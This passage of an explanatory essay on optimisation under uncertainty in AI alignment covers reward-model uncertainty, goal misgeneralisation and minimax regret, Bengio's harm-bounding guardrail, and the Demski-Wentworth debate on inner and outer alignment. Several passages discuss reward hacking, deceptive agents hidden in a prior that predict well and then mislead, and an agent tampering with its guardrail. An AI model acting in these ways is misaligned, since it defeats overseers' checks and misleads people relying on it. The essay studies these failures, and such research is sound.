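For reward models, comparisons between answers supply a unit of sorts. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that people prefer answer a to answer b is

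1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

A difference of 1 in reward then means that people choose the higher-reward answer about 73 percent of the time. The difference measures how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters. Correcting a spelling mistake may therefore change the reward more than removing a medical claim that could injure someone, because nearly everyone prefers correct spelling while opinion divides over the claim.

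The manager can avoid the problem by ruling out only dominated plans. This requires no common unit, but it can't rank X against Y.

### Minimax regret and goal misgeneralisation

The scale problem doesn't arise if there is only one true reward function and the danger is that a system will learn to pursue something else. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a simulated mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to that corner instead of looking for the cheese.

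They call finding the cheese the true goal and going to the corner a proxy goal. A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than C below the best possible result on the true goal. They consider a shift in which C-distinguishing mazes make up a small share α of training mazes and a larger share β of mazes after deployment. The remaining mazes are non-distinguishing.

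Real training finds only approximately optimal policies, so the theorems allow an error of ε. In the first theorem, total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the highest expected reward in training but, after deployment, pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short on the true goal by more than βC. This is because a mouse that always runs to the corner loses nothing in non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α and ε both at 1 percent, β at 100 percent and C at 0.5, a mouse could lose at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 after deployment.

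The second theorem concerns minimax expected regret, which is Savage's rule with mazes in place of summers. An opponent chooses the mazes in which the policy has the most regret, and training tries to minimise it. Any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective comes within ε of the best true result after deployment, whatever the mix of mazes. The guarantee holds because the mouse sees the whole maze before it moves, so a perfect policy would have no regret in any maze. A policy within ε of the optimum therefore has at most ε regret in every maze, and so in every mix. If the mouse could see only part of the maze, some regret might be unavoidable, and the guarantee would be weaker by that amount.

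The experiments used three kinds of maze and varied the share of training mazes that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. In two kinds, ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes produced mice that pursued the wrong goal unless the share was around 10 percent. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this.

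The regret-based methods store mazes where the mouse's regret seems highest and train the mouse on them. With the cheese in the corner, all of them worked at a share of 1 percent. The strongest method also edited stored mazes to make similar ones, and the researchers gave it the exact best score for each maze. It worked at every nonzero share they tested.

In practice a developer has to estimate the best possible score, and the method can fail if the estimate is bad. In a harder task with keys and chests, the researchers used the highest score the mouse had achieved in a maze as the estimate for that maze. The mouse seldom did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimate was too low in the mazes that mattered. As a result, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

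Training on the mazes with the lowest scores, which is maximin, failed. For most training mixtures, about 80 percent of the opponent's stored mazes were unsolvable because walls cut off the cheese, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary corner mazes. The mouse learned little from them and did badly even in mazes with the cheese in its usual place. Every policy scores zero in an unsolvable maze, as with the meteor in the bandit game. Every policy therefore has zero regret there, so under minimax regret the opponent gains nothing by choosing it.

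These results are a strong argument for using regret rather than maximin in training, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the rare mazes. The trainers know the goal, even though the mouse doesn't. If they had mistakenly rewarded it for reaching the corner, searching for high-regret mazes would have trained it to reach the corner more reliably.

### From inverse reward design to reward ensembles

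Designers make mistakes of that kind, usually because they think only of common cases. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design to address this, treating a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations she had in mind. Suppose she wrote one for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot then comes to lava. Many possible objectives fit what she wrote but assign different values to lava. A robot that plans for the worst of these objectives avoids the lava, but it may also avoid anything else that is new, such as a bridge.

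Researchers later applied similar caution to language models by training several reward models and comparing their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, trace three ways of combining the scores to Thomas Coste and colleagues. One takes the mean, another takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues connect all three to the formula

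−β ln E[e^(−r/β)]

where r is the uncertain reward. This is the worst case that Hansen and Sargent's penalty gives, with β as the penalty for each unit of relative entropy. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If r is normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose eight reward models give an answer 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

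| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At β = 0.1 the variance rule gives a score far below −1, which is the lowest score from any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues warn of this, but still recommend the rule as a default because developers usually have too few models to estimate more than a variance. Even the variance estimate is unreliable, with a relative error of about 71 percent for five models.

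They also suggest setting β equal to the penalty that developers already use to keep a trained model's answers close to the original's, so that nobody has to tune a separate number. But they acknowledge that the two penalties do different jobs and need not be equal, so this choice is convenient but doesn't establish how much caution is right. Their paper also gives a Bayesian derivation that leads to the same formula with the signs reversed. With that formula, the answer in the table scores about 0.81 at β = 1, so uncertainty raises its reward.

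Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that such ensembles reduce reward hacking. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce it but don't eliminate it, because the models can share faults. If all ten models overrate long answers, neither the minimum nor the variance of their scores will show the error.

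### Pessimistic reward models

A developer can also make a single reward model pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, first train a reward model in the usual way. They then repeatedly find the answers that best exploit it and lower its rewards for them, provided it still predicts people's recorded preferences well. They measure these rewards relative to those of a reference model's answers. This provides the common zero, because adding a constant to every answer's reward then has no effect.

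They tested the method on summaries written by a model with about a billion parameters. A larger language model judged how often these summaries were better than ones written by people. In the table, "penalty" means the usual penalty for moving away from the original model's answers.

| | Wins with the penalty | Wins without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% | 40.8% |

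Without the penalty, ordinary training collapsed but pessimistic training did not. However, the best result with pessimism was only 0.6 points above the best without it, so developers would have gained almost nothing on this task by changing methods. The gain was larger on film reviews, where the aim was positive sentiment and the researchers knew the true reward. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, the usual one 91.8 and the best alternative 95.0. Xu and colleagues also prove a performance guarantee, but it again assumes realisability, meaning that the reward model can represent the true reward function.

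Yu and colleagues instead lower the reward of unfamiliar answers. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unusual, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the reward. They trained this network only on GSM8K questions but tested it on GSM8K and two other question sets. The table gives accuracy in percent when choosing from 512 answers.

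| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with the penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty clearly helped. But on GSM8K the reward model added less than a point to the penalty alone, and on the other two sets using it made the results worse. Most of the benefit came from avoiding odd answers, as a quantiliser does, and not from weighing rival views of what a good answer is. A developer would therefore gain less from the penalty if the best answers were unusual.

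Distributionally robust methods from operations research protect against a different error. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train a reward model to do well on the worst distribution of questions within a given distance of the training data. A distance of 0.2 allows up to a fifth of the probability to move to other examples. For a two-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.3 to 72.9 percent at that distance. The standard errors were 0.4 and 0.5, so the overall gain may be due to chance. Accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 66.8 to 71.4 percent, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 45.0 to 42.5 percent.

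At a radius of 1, which allows any reweighting of the examples, average accuracy was 46.4 percent, below the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing. A set that wide makes the worst case useless, as it did for the bettor who would refuse any odds on a tennis match. Even at a good radius, the method protects only against a change in the questions. If the people who compared the answers consistently preferred flattery, a reward model trained this way would still learn to reward it.

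### Bounding harm over plausible theories

A developer can try to block actions that might do serious harm instead of ranking actions by a doubtful objective. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories about the world. All the theories fit the evidence equally well and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the correct member is in a minority, a majority vote may approve a harmful action. To be sure of not underestimating the risk, the committee must use the highest probability of harm that any member gives.

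When some theories fit the evidence better than others, Bengio and colleagues choose the theory τ that maximises

P(τ | data) × P(harm | action, τ)

They then use the chance of harm under that theory as a bound on the true chance. Suppose three theories have these probabilities.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
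| Second | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The second theory has the largest product, so the bound is 20 percent. The average chance of harm is about 2.8 percent, and the highest under any theory is 90 percent. A guardrail that blocks actions when the bound is above 5 percent would block this one, but a guardrail that used the average would allow it.

The bound is correct whenever the true theory is also the most probable one. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its probability is no larger, so its chance of harm is at least as large. Bengio and colleagues prove that with independent observations from a fixed source, the true theory eventually becomes and remains the most probable, provided its prior probability was above zero. They don't say how long this takes in general. Until then the bound can fail. If the third theory in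 the table is true, for example, the real risk is 90 percent, not 20.

They also consider data that aren't independent, for which their bounds hold only with some stated probability. A standard argument gives such a bound for any amount of data. If the true theory generates the data, the ratio of its prior to its current probability has a mean of at most 1, and the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's current probability never falls below δ times its prior. The developer can then use as a bound the highest chance of harm among all theories whose current probability is at least δ times their prior.

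Suppose she accepts a 5 percent chance of failure and believes that the true theory's prior was at least 0.1. She must then include every theory with a current probability of at least 0.005. That includes the third one, so the bound rises to 90 percent. If the true theory's prior might have been one in a million, she must include almost any theory she can think of, and the guardrail may block nearly everything. How cautious the guardrail is therefore depends on a prior she cannot check.

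The theories can also disagree about what counts as harm, so the method covers some uncertainty about the objective. But the developer still needs data that carry information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave producing such data to later work. They also point out that an agent might tamper with the guardrail by seeking situations in which harm occurs but the system records none. In 2025 Bengio and others proposed a broader design, Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that would weigh rival theories and could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems.

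Because harm in this method either happens or doesn't, its probability means the same thing under every theory, and the scale problem doesn't arise. The drawback is that the guardrail makes no distinction between a broken fence and a poisoned well if both count as harm, and takes no account of the good a blocked action would have done. A developer who wanted to include severity and benefits would again have to find a common unit.

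## Whether optimisation under uncertainty is a separate notion

Maximin, minimax regret, quantiles and lower expectations all give each option a score, and a computer can then search for the option with the best score. If optimisation under uncertainty involves nothing more than this, uncertainty adds only a choice of formula to the theory of optimisation. John Wentworth and Abram Demski, both AI alignment researchers, disagreed about this in the comments on Demski's May 2021 post, *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*.

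### Inner and outer alignment

A developer trains an AI system by searching for settings of its internal numbers that score well on some measure, called the outer objective. In Demski's rough definitions, outer alignment fails when this objective doesn't meet our needs, and inner alignment fails when the trained system has an internal objective that doesn't match the outer one. For example, the simulated mouse learned to run to the corner of the maze instead of the cheese, which is a failure of inner alignment.

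The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. It was mainly about mesa-optimisers, trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Demski thought people misunderstood the problem because most work on it was informal, and his post outlined a plan for a long document that would define it formally.

### Wentworth's argument

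Wentworth argued that an objective has no meaning without a prior or some data. When someone maximises the expected value of u(X), X is a variable in their model of the world, and only that model connects X to the world itself. The grower's payoffs depend on whether the summer is wet, mixed or dry, so they have no meaning for someone whose model doesn't distinguish those kinds of summer.

He illustrated this with an image classifier. Suppose a developer trains one to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by minimising

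Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

where x_i is a photo, y_i is its label, f is the classifier and ℓ measures the error. If she writes ℓ so that it swaps the two labels before comparing them, the classifier will learn to call deadly mushrooms edible, and everyone will blame the objective. But if she writes ℓ correctly and a clerk swaps all the labels in the data, every term in the sum is the same as before, so she gets the same classifier.

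Probabilities and payoffs can replace each other in a similar way. An option's expected payoff depends only on the products p(s)u(a, s), so if the grower halves the weight of a wet summer and doubles every crop's payoff in a wet summer, her ranking of the crops doesn't change. Someone watching her choose couldn't tell whether she expected a wet summer or especially valued what she would harvest in it. Savage's theorem yields a unique prior only because his postulates require a given result to be equally good in every state.

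Wentworth concluded that developers have to specify the objective, the data and any prior together. If they get all of these right, the system with the best score is good by definition. The search could still miss that system and return one that contains something harmful, and Wentworth used "inner alignment" only for this danger. Demski objected that optimisation under uncertainty is different from optimisation. Wentworth asked what it could be other than taking an expectation, a minimum or a quantile, which turns the problem into ordinary optimisation.

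The mushroom example shows that the data and the objective together determine the result, but there may still be good reasons to keep them separate. A mushroom expert could find the clerk's mistakes without knowing how the developer measures error. Demski made a similar point about priors, which people can largely specify separately from their values.

### Dr Nefarious

Wentworth's main example is an agent called Dr Nefarious, who wants to manipulate other agents' models. Suppose a bank asks an AI system to predict what message Dr Nefarious will send tomorrow. He knows about the system, so he decides to send whatever text would do the most harm if the bank's staff read it tonight. If the system predicts him accurately, it displays that text, and he gets what he wants without sending anything. If the system's answer doesn't depend on what he would do, he can't exploit it, but the bank learns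 nothing about him. The bank could avoid the problem by not asking, but it may need to know what he is planning.

Wentworth classed this as a failure of outer alignment, although the hostile agent inside the system's model makes it look like an inner one. Even a perfect search for the most accurate predictor would lead to the harmful text, so the mistake was to ask for accurate prediction in this case. Nobody knows how to write down what to ask for instead. Demski thought it could be both kinds of failure. Wentworth agreed in principle but saw little use in the inner label, because developers would have to solve the outer problem anyway, and would then have only the imperfect search to worry about.

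| Failure | Wentworth | Demski |
|---|---|---|
| The objective rewards the wrong thing | Outer | Outer |
| Dr Nefarious exploits an accurate prediction | Outer | Both |
| The prior favours a hypothesis containing a hostile agent | Outer | Inner, and perhaps also outer |
| The search misses the best system and returns one containing a hostile agent | Inner | Inner |

Steven Byrnes, another commenter, wanted a separate category for defence against adversaries. He argued that nobody would call it an alignment problem if a hacker broke into an AI system and changed its goals. He also suggested that just imagining an adversary might expose a system to a similar attack, though he wasn't convinced that this would happen in practice.

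### Demski's examples

Demski used "well-defined optimisation" to mean a problem that comes with everything needed to score each option. He argued that machine learning problems rarely meet this definition. Developers want a system that will be accurate on the data it processes after deployment. They don't have those data, so they minimise its error on training data instead, often with a penalty for complexity. He added that if they could calculate the expected accuracy they want, they probably wouldn't search for a model, and would use the calculation to make each decision directly.

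His clearest example is early stopping, in which a developer ends training while the training error is still falling. Suppose a model gets 8 percent of training cases wrong after 10 passes through the data and 1 percent wrong after 50, while its error on cases it hasn't seen rises from 10 percent to 14 percent. The developer keeps the earlier version, even though it scores worse on the objective she gave the search. Stopping early could never help if she only wanted to optimise that objective.

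In simple cases, Wentworth can reply that early stopping amounts to having a prior. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number w, which starts at 0, and the training error is lowest at ŵ. If each step of training closes a tenth of the remaining gap, then after t steps

w = ŵ(1 − 0.9^t)

which is about 0.52ŵ after seven steps. A Bayesian whose prior for w is centred on 0 and about as informative as the data would also settle on roughly half of ŵ, provided the prior and the errors are normally distributed.

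Demski accepted that one can always supply a prior, but argued that doing so is usually so impractical that developers don't consider what their prior might be. If they did write one down, they would need ordinary machine learning to approximate what it implied.

The developer could also say that she was optimising accuracy on held-out cases all along, and that the number of passes was one more thing to choose. But held-out accuracy is a proxy too, and it becomes misleading when she uses it to choose among enough models. If she tested 1,000 models that guess at random on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, the best would appear to be right about 66 percent of the time.

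Demski's other example was online convex optimisation, which the newsvendor uses when she adjusts her order each day by a fixed rule, without a prior. He thought judging such methods by their regret bounds was usually better than reducing them to maximisation, and he preferred Kosoy's approach to decision theory for this reason.

Wentworth's reduction covers this example if we treat a whole learning method as one option and a whole sequence of results as one state. A method's score is then its largest cumulative regret. This problem is well defined but enormous. The grower's complete ten-year plan must name a crop for each of the 29,524 possible weather histories, so with three crops there are 3^29,524 plans. She only has to track three numbers if she uses exponential weights instead.

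### Selection and control

Demski called his distinction the current version of one he drew in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process, such as a program that searches for good settings of a neural network, can try any option and get a score for it, and only the option it finally returns matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, can follow only one path. Its sensors provide some information along the way, but the full result comes too late to choose again, and each move affects which moves are still possible. The grower is selecting when she compares crops in a table and controlling when she sows her field.

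A chess program does both, because it searches many possible positions but can't take back a move. A search like this inside a controller can do only as well as its model of the world allows. Demski therefore compared the distinction to the difference between a map and the territory. In *Embedded Agency*, he and Scott Garrabrant described the same difficulty for an agent that is part of its environment. It can't treat the environment as a function and test inputs to see the outputs, and it has to rely on a model small enough to fit inside the world it describes.

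Demski tried to sharpen the distinction between selection and control but kept finding counterexamples. Perfect feedback doesn't define selection, because the search methods that train neural networks often get noisy scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He came closest by proposing that only the final result counts in selection, while every result along the way counts in control. This makes a bandit problem one of control, as he wanted, but it also makes natural selection look like control. He ended the essay by saying he was probably still somewhat confused.

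The distinction matters for safety. Hubinger and colleagues counted a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally, which excludes plants and thermostats because they bring about particular results without comparing alternatives. Demski warned that a powerful system that doesn't search internally could still be severely misaligned, though it wouldn't plan a betrayal.

Training a neural network seems to fall on both sides. In 2019 it was an example of selection, because a developer can try many settings and score each one, but in 2021 it was Demski's main example of optimisation under uncertainty. The essay suggests reconciling the two by viewing training both from the inside, where it selects settings by their training error, and from the outside, where it produces one system that then has to perform well in the world. On this reading, the distinction is between two ways of analysing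 a process, so the same process can be well-defined optimisation in one analysis and optimisation under uncertainty in the other.

### Rare errors in a prior

Demski sees the main problem as that a prior can be good on average and still cause a disaster. Paul Christiano had raised this worry about the Solomonoff prior, which halves a computer program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs might contain agents with their own aims, which could predict well until their predictions mattered and then mislead whoever relied on them.

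Suppose the shortest true description of some data is 110 bits long, and a program containing such an agent is 100 bits long. If both have predicted everything correctly so far, the evidence favours neither, and the harmful program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight. When they first disagree, the predictor favours the harmful program's prediction at odds of about 1,000 to 1.

This prior is excellent by ordinary statistical standards. Statisticians can measure a prediction's loss in bits, by counting how many times 1 must be halved to reach the probability the prediction gave the actual outcome. This predictor's total loss can't exceed the true program's by more than 110 bits, however many predictions it makes. The one disastrous error accounts for only about 10 of those bits.

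Demski separated "mundane" questions about a prior, such as whether it converges as evidence comes in, from "extraordinary" questions about single events. He thought existing statistical tools could handle the mundane questions, but the extraordinary ones seemed to need new concepts. This distinction fits badly with his preference for regret bounds. A regret bound limits only total regret, so it can still allow disastrous single losses.

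Kosoy, also commenting on the post, proposed a consensus algorithm, which acts only when all sufficiently plausible hypotheses agree. In the example, it would stop when the two programs disagreed, provided it still treated a hypothesis with less than a thousandth of the leading one's weight as plausible. She acknowledged that such methods need a good enough prior and sacrifice some capability for safety. Bengio and colleagues later used a similar idea, taking the highest chance of harm among plausible theories. This suggests that a more cautious criterion can deal with at least some of Demski's extraordinary questions.

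Hubinger's concern was more practical. Neural networks have an implicit prior, in that training finds some systems more easily than others. He thought that this prior might favour harmful systems even if the Solomonoff prior did not, and doubted that the two priors were closely related.

### Where the two agreed

Demski and Wentworth agreed that assuming a prior turns optimisation under uncertainty into well-defined optimisation. According to Demski, everyone in the discussion also accepted that somebody has to deal with hostile agents in the prior, and disagreed only about whether to call this an inner or an outer problem. He would change his mind if he had a reason to think that solving outer alignment, in the intuitive sense, would remove those agents.

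They also agreed informally that one might separate what an objective refers to in the world from how a system handles uncertainty. Wentworth had suggested this, but thought it would need a very different approach from both today's machine learning and Bayesianism. As a temporary measure, Demski treated the utility function as the part that refers to the world, and the search and the prior together as the part that handles uncertainty. In a neural network, it may be impossible to separate these two parts.

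Wentworth was still partly confused and partly unconvinced. Examples like early stopping didn't seem to him to be about uncertainty in the usual sense, and he thought the idea needed a better name. He has a point, because *Embedded Agency* had used "optimization under uncertainty" for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI starts with a prior over environments and maximises expected reward, so it has a well-defined problem by Demski's later definitions. Demski considered writing a post to clarify the idea and argue that it was central, but said he didn't have time then. His comments contain examples and provisional definitions, but no formal theory.

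### Where the reduction loses something

Someone who calls optimisation under uncertainty a separate notion could mean any of four things:

- It uses a different criterion, such as maximin in place of expected value.
- It uses a different standard of success, such as a regret bound in place of the highest score.
- It uses a different process, which may deliberately stop short of the best score.
- It has to work with an incomplete list of states.

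If only the criterion differs, the reduction to ordinary optimisation loses almost nothing. Once the grower has chosen maximin, finding the best crop is an ordinary optimisation problem. The exceptions are rules that don't produce a complete ranking. When the chance of a wet summer lay between 0.20 and 0.50, none of the grower's three crops beat another under every prior. Scores can't represent this, because they would make one crop better than another or make them equal. The gap in the ranking could be useful for safety, since an AI system that can't rank two drastic plans has a reason to ask a person which to choose, and it loses that reason if the designer fills the gap with a score.

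Real training finds only approximately optimal systems, so a developer needs to know how badly a system can behave when its score is close to the best. That depends on the standard of success. Looking for the cheese is optimal for the simulated mouse under both average reward in training and minimax regret, but a mouse that always runs to the corner can come close to the optimum only on average reward. Under Wentworth's account, the resulting failure would count as imperfect search, which is correct but leaves out that changing the objective could prevent it.

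The case for a different process is stronger still. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a language model's accuracy on school maths eventually fell as the reward model chose from more answers. Someone who treats the reward model's score as the objective would describe choosing from more answers as a better search, which gives no reason to expect accuracy to fall.

Redefining the options can often restore the reduction to ordinary optimisation. A quantiliser, for example, solves a well-defined problem if its options are probability distributions over actions. But an engineer who thinks of the actions as the options might try to improve it by making it always take the highest-scoring action, which would remove its limit on expected harm.

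Nobody knows how to write down the corresponding problem for early stopping in a large neural network. Wentworth could answer that in all these cases the developer has specified the wrong objective, and that a perfect search is safe with the right one. Adam Shimi replied in the thread that specifying what we want so precisely seems basically impossible, because it is about as hard as specifying the exact result. Until someone can specify it that precisely, developers have to use objectives for which a better search may give a worse result.

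### States that nobody has listed

A chooser whose list of states is incomplete has a different problem, because every criterion requires a value for each option in every state. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning mostly ignores this problem. They use "Knightian uncertainty" for unknown unknowns, events that nobody has thought of. This is narrower than the usual sense, which also covers Ellsberg's bettor, who knows every possible colour but not the probabilities.

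Their main target is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise reward. Its standard mathematics assumes that the world after deployment is the same as in training and does not change. It usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a harm of 10,000 that comes a thousand steps later counts as about 0.43 now. Training normally happens in separate episodes, so a robot that wears out its motors to finish slightly faster may receive no penalty, even if the wear builds up over its working life.

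Average reward also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 self-driving cars, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day. It will average one failure a day whether the cars fail independently or all fail together about once every three years, in some rare kind of weather. A city's emergency services could cope with one failure a day but perhaps not with 1,000 at once.

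Researchers have relaxed many of these assumptions. Robust methods let the probabilities vary within a set, and meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt to new ones. Lehman and colleagues reply that a person still has to choose the set or the range of tasks. Allowing for more uncertainty about how cars and pedestrians behave doesn't prepare a self-driving car for a new kind of road user.

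They don't think a neural network's ability to generalise solves the problem either. A network that has learned to judge whether mushrooms are safe by the size and thickness of their caps will probably classify an unknown species as edible if it resembles several edible ones, but a sensible forager would leave it alone. A Bayesian can answer that the forager has a prior too, based on what people know about unfamiliar mushrooms. This answer works for mushrooms because finding an unfamiliar species is itself a familiar kind of event, but it helps less with events that belong to no familiar kind. Lehman and colleagues quote John Kay and Mervyn King, who point out that someone would have to invent the wheel before giving a probability for its invention.

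Another of their examples is an aeroplane that carries more fuel than it needs to reach its destination. The extra fuel costs a little money in normal conditions but helps in many kinds of emergency, including ones nobody has predicted. Suppose an airline lists every delay and diversion it can think of, and loads enough fuel for all of them. Any further fuel adds weight and has no benefit in any state on the list, so carrying it is dominated. Expected value, minimax regret and every other criterion that respects dominance will therefore rule it out.

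This makes the aeroplane less safe, because it is now less able to survive whatever the airline failed to list. But that isn't a reason to adopt Demski's notion in particular, because regret bounds and early stopping don't supply the missing states either. The airline could make the problem well defined again by adding a state called "something else" and guessing the value of spare fuel in that state, but the amount of fuel would then depend entirely on the guess.

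Developers usually "anticipate and train", collecting all the situations they can think of and training one system on them. Lehman and colleagues look to biological evolution for an alternative. Zebra mussels evolved somewhere quite different from the Great Lakes, but they spread rapidly there after arriving in the ballast tanks of ships from Europe in the late 1980s. Evolution works by "diversify and filter". It keeps producing varied organisms, each in effect a bet on how to survive, and those that fail die out. New adaptations create unforeseen problems for other species, which tests them further. The test has no fixed time limit, and evolution can change any part of an organism, including how it learns.

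This filter is hard to use for safety because it works through failure. If 1,000 different designs meet an unforeseen event and 50 survive, the filter has worked, but a company that had deployed all of them would have had 950 accidents. A long record of survival doesn't guarantee future survival either, as Lehman and colleagues acknowledge with the example of trilobites, which flourished for over 200 million years and then died out. A developer could do the filtering in simulation, with unusual test cases that people or language models invent, but that still requires listing the cases.

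Pope (2023) had already argued, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. Each generation of animals goes through billions of learning steps, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die, leaving only a slight change in the balance of traits. AI training keeps what a system has learned. Pope was writing about sudden jumps in capability, not robustness, but this difference gives some reason to doubt that AI developers need evolution's method.

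Lehman and colleagues don't recommend today's evolutionary algorithms, which usually converge on one solution to a fixed problem. They know of no work that has directly tackled unknown unknowns with open-ended search, and they admit that formalising such uncertainty seems almost paradoxical. They also accept that language models succeed in many open-ended situations, which they attribute to very broad training data and surprisingly good generalisation.

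One of their examples was already becoming less convincing when they wrote. They cited ARC, a set of puzzles designed to test whether a system can acquire new skills, which language models had done poorly on until recently. Their references include a 2024 report by François Chollet, who designed the test, that OpenAI's o3 model had achieved a breakthrough score. The score is evidence against the view that current methods can't produce systems that handle unfamiliar tasks. It is weaker evidence about unknown unknowns, because Chollet published ARC in 2019, so developers had about five years to prepare for that type of puzzle, even if they hadn't seen the particular tasks.

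For AI safety, Lehman and colleagues recommend building systems that recognise unfamiliar situations and adapt to them, instead of trying to anticipate every change. They point out that recognising such a situation is not enough, because the right response depends on the details. A forager can safely leave an unknown mushroom alone, but a self-driving car that stops whenever it sees something new may cause a crash on a motorway.
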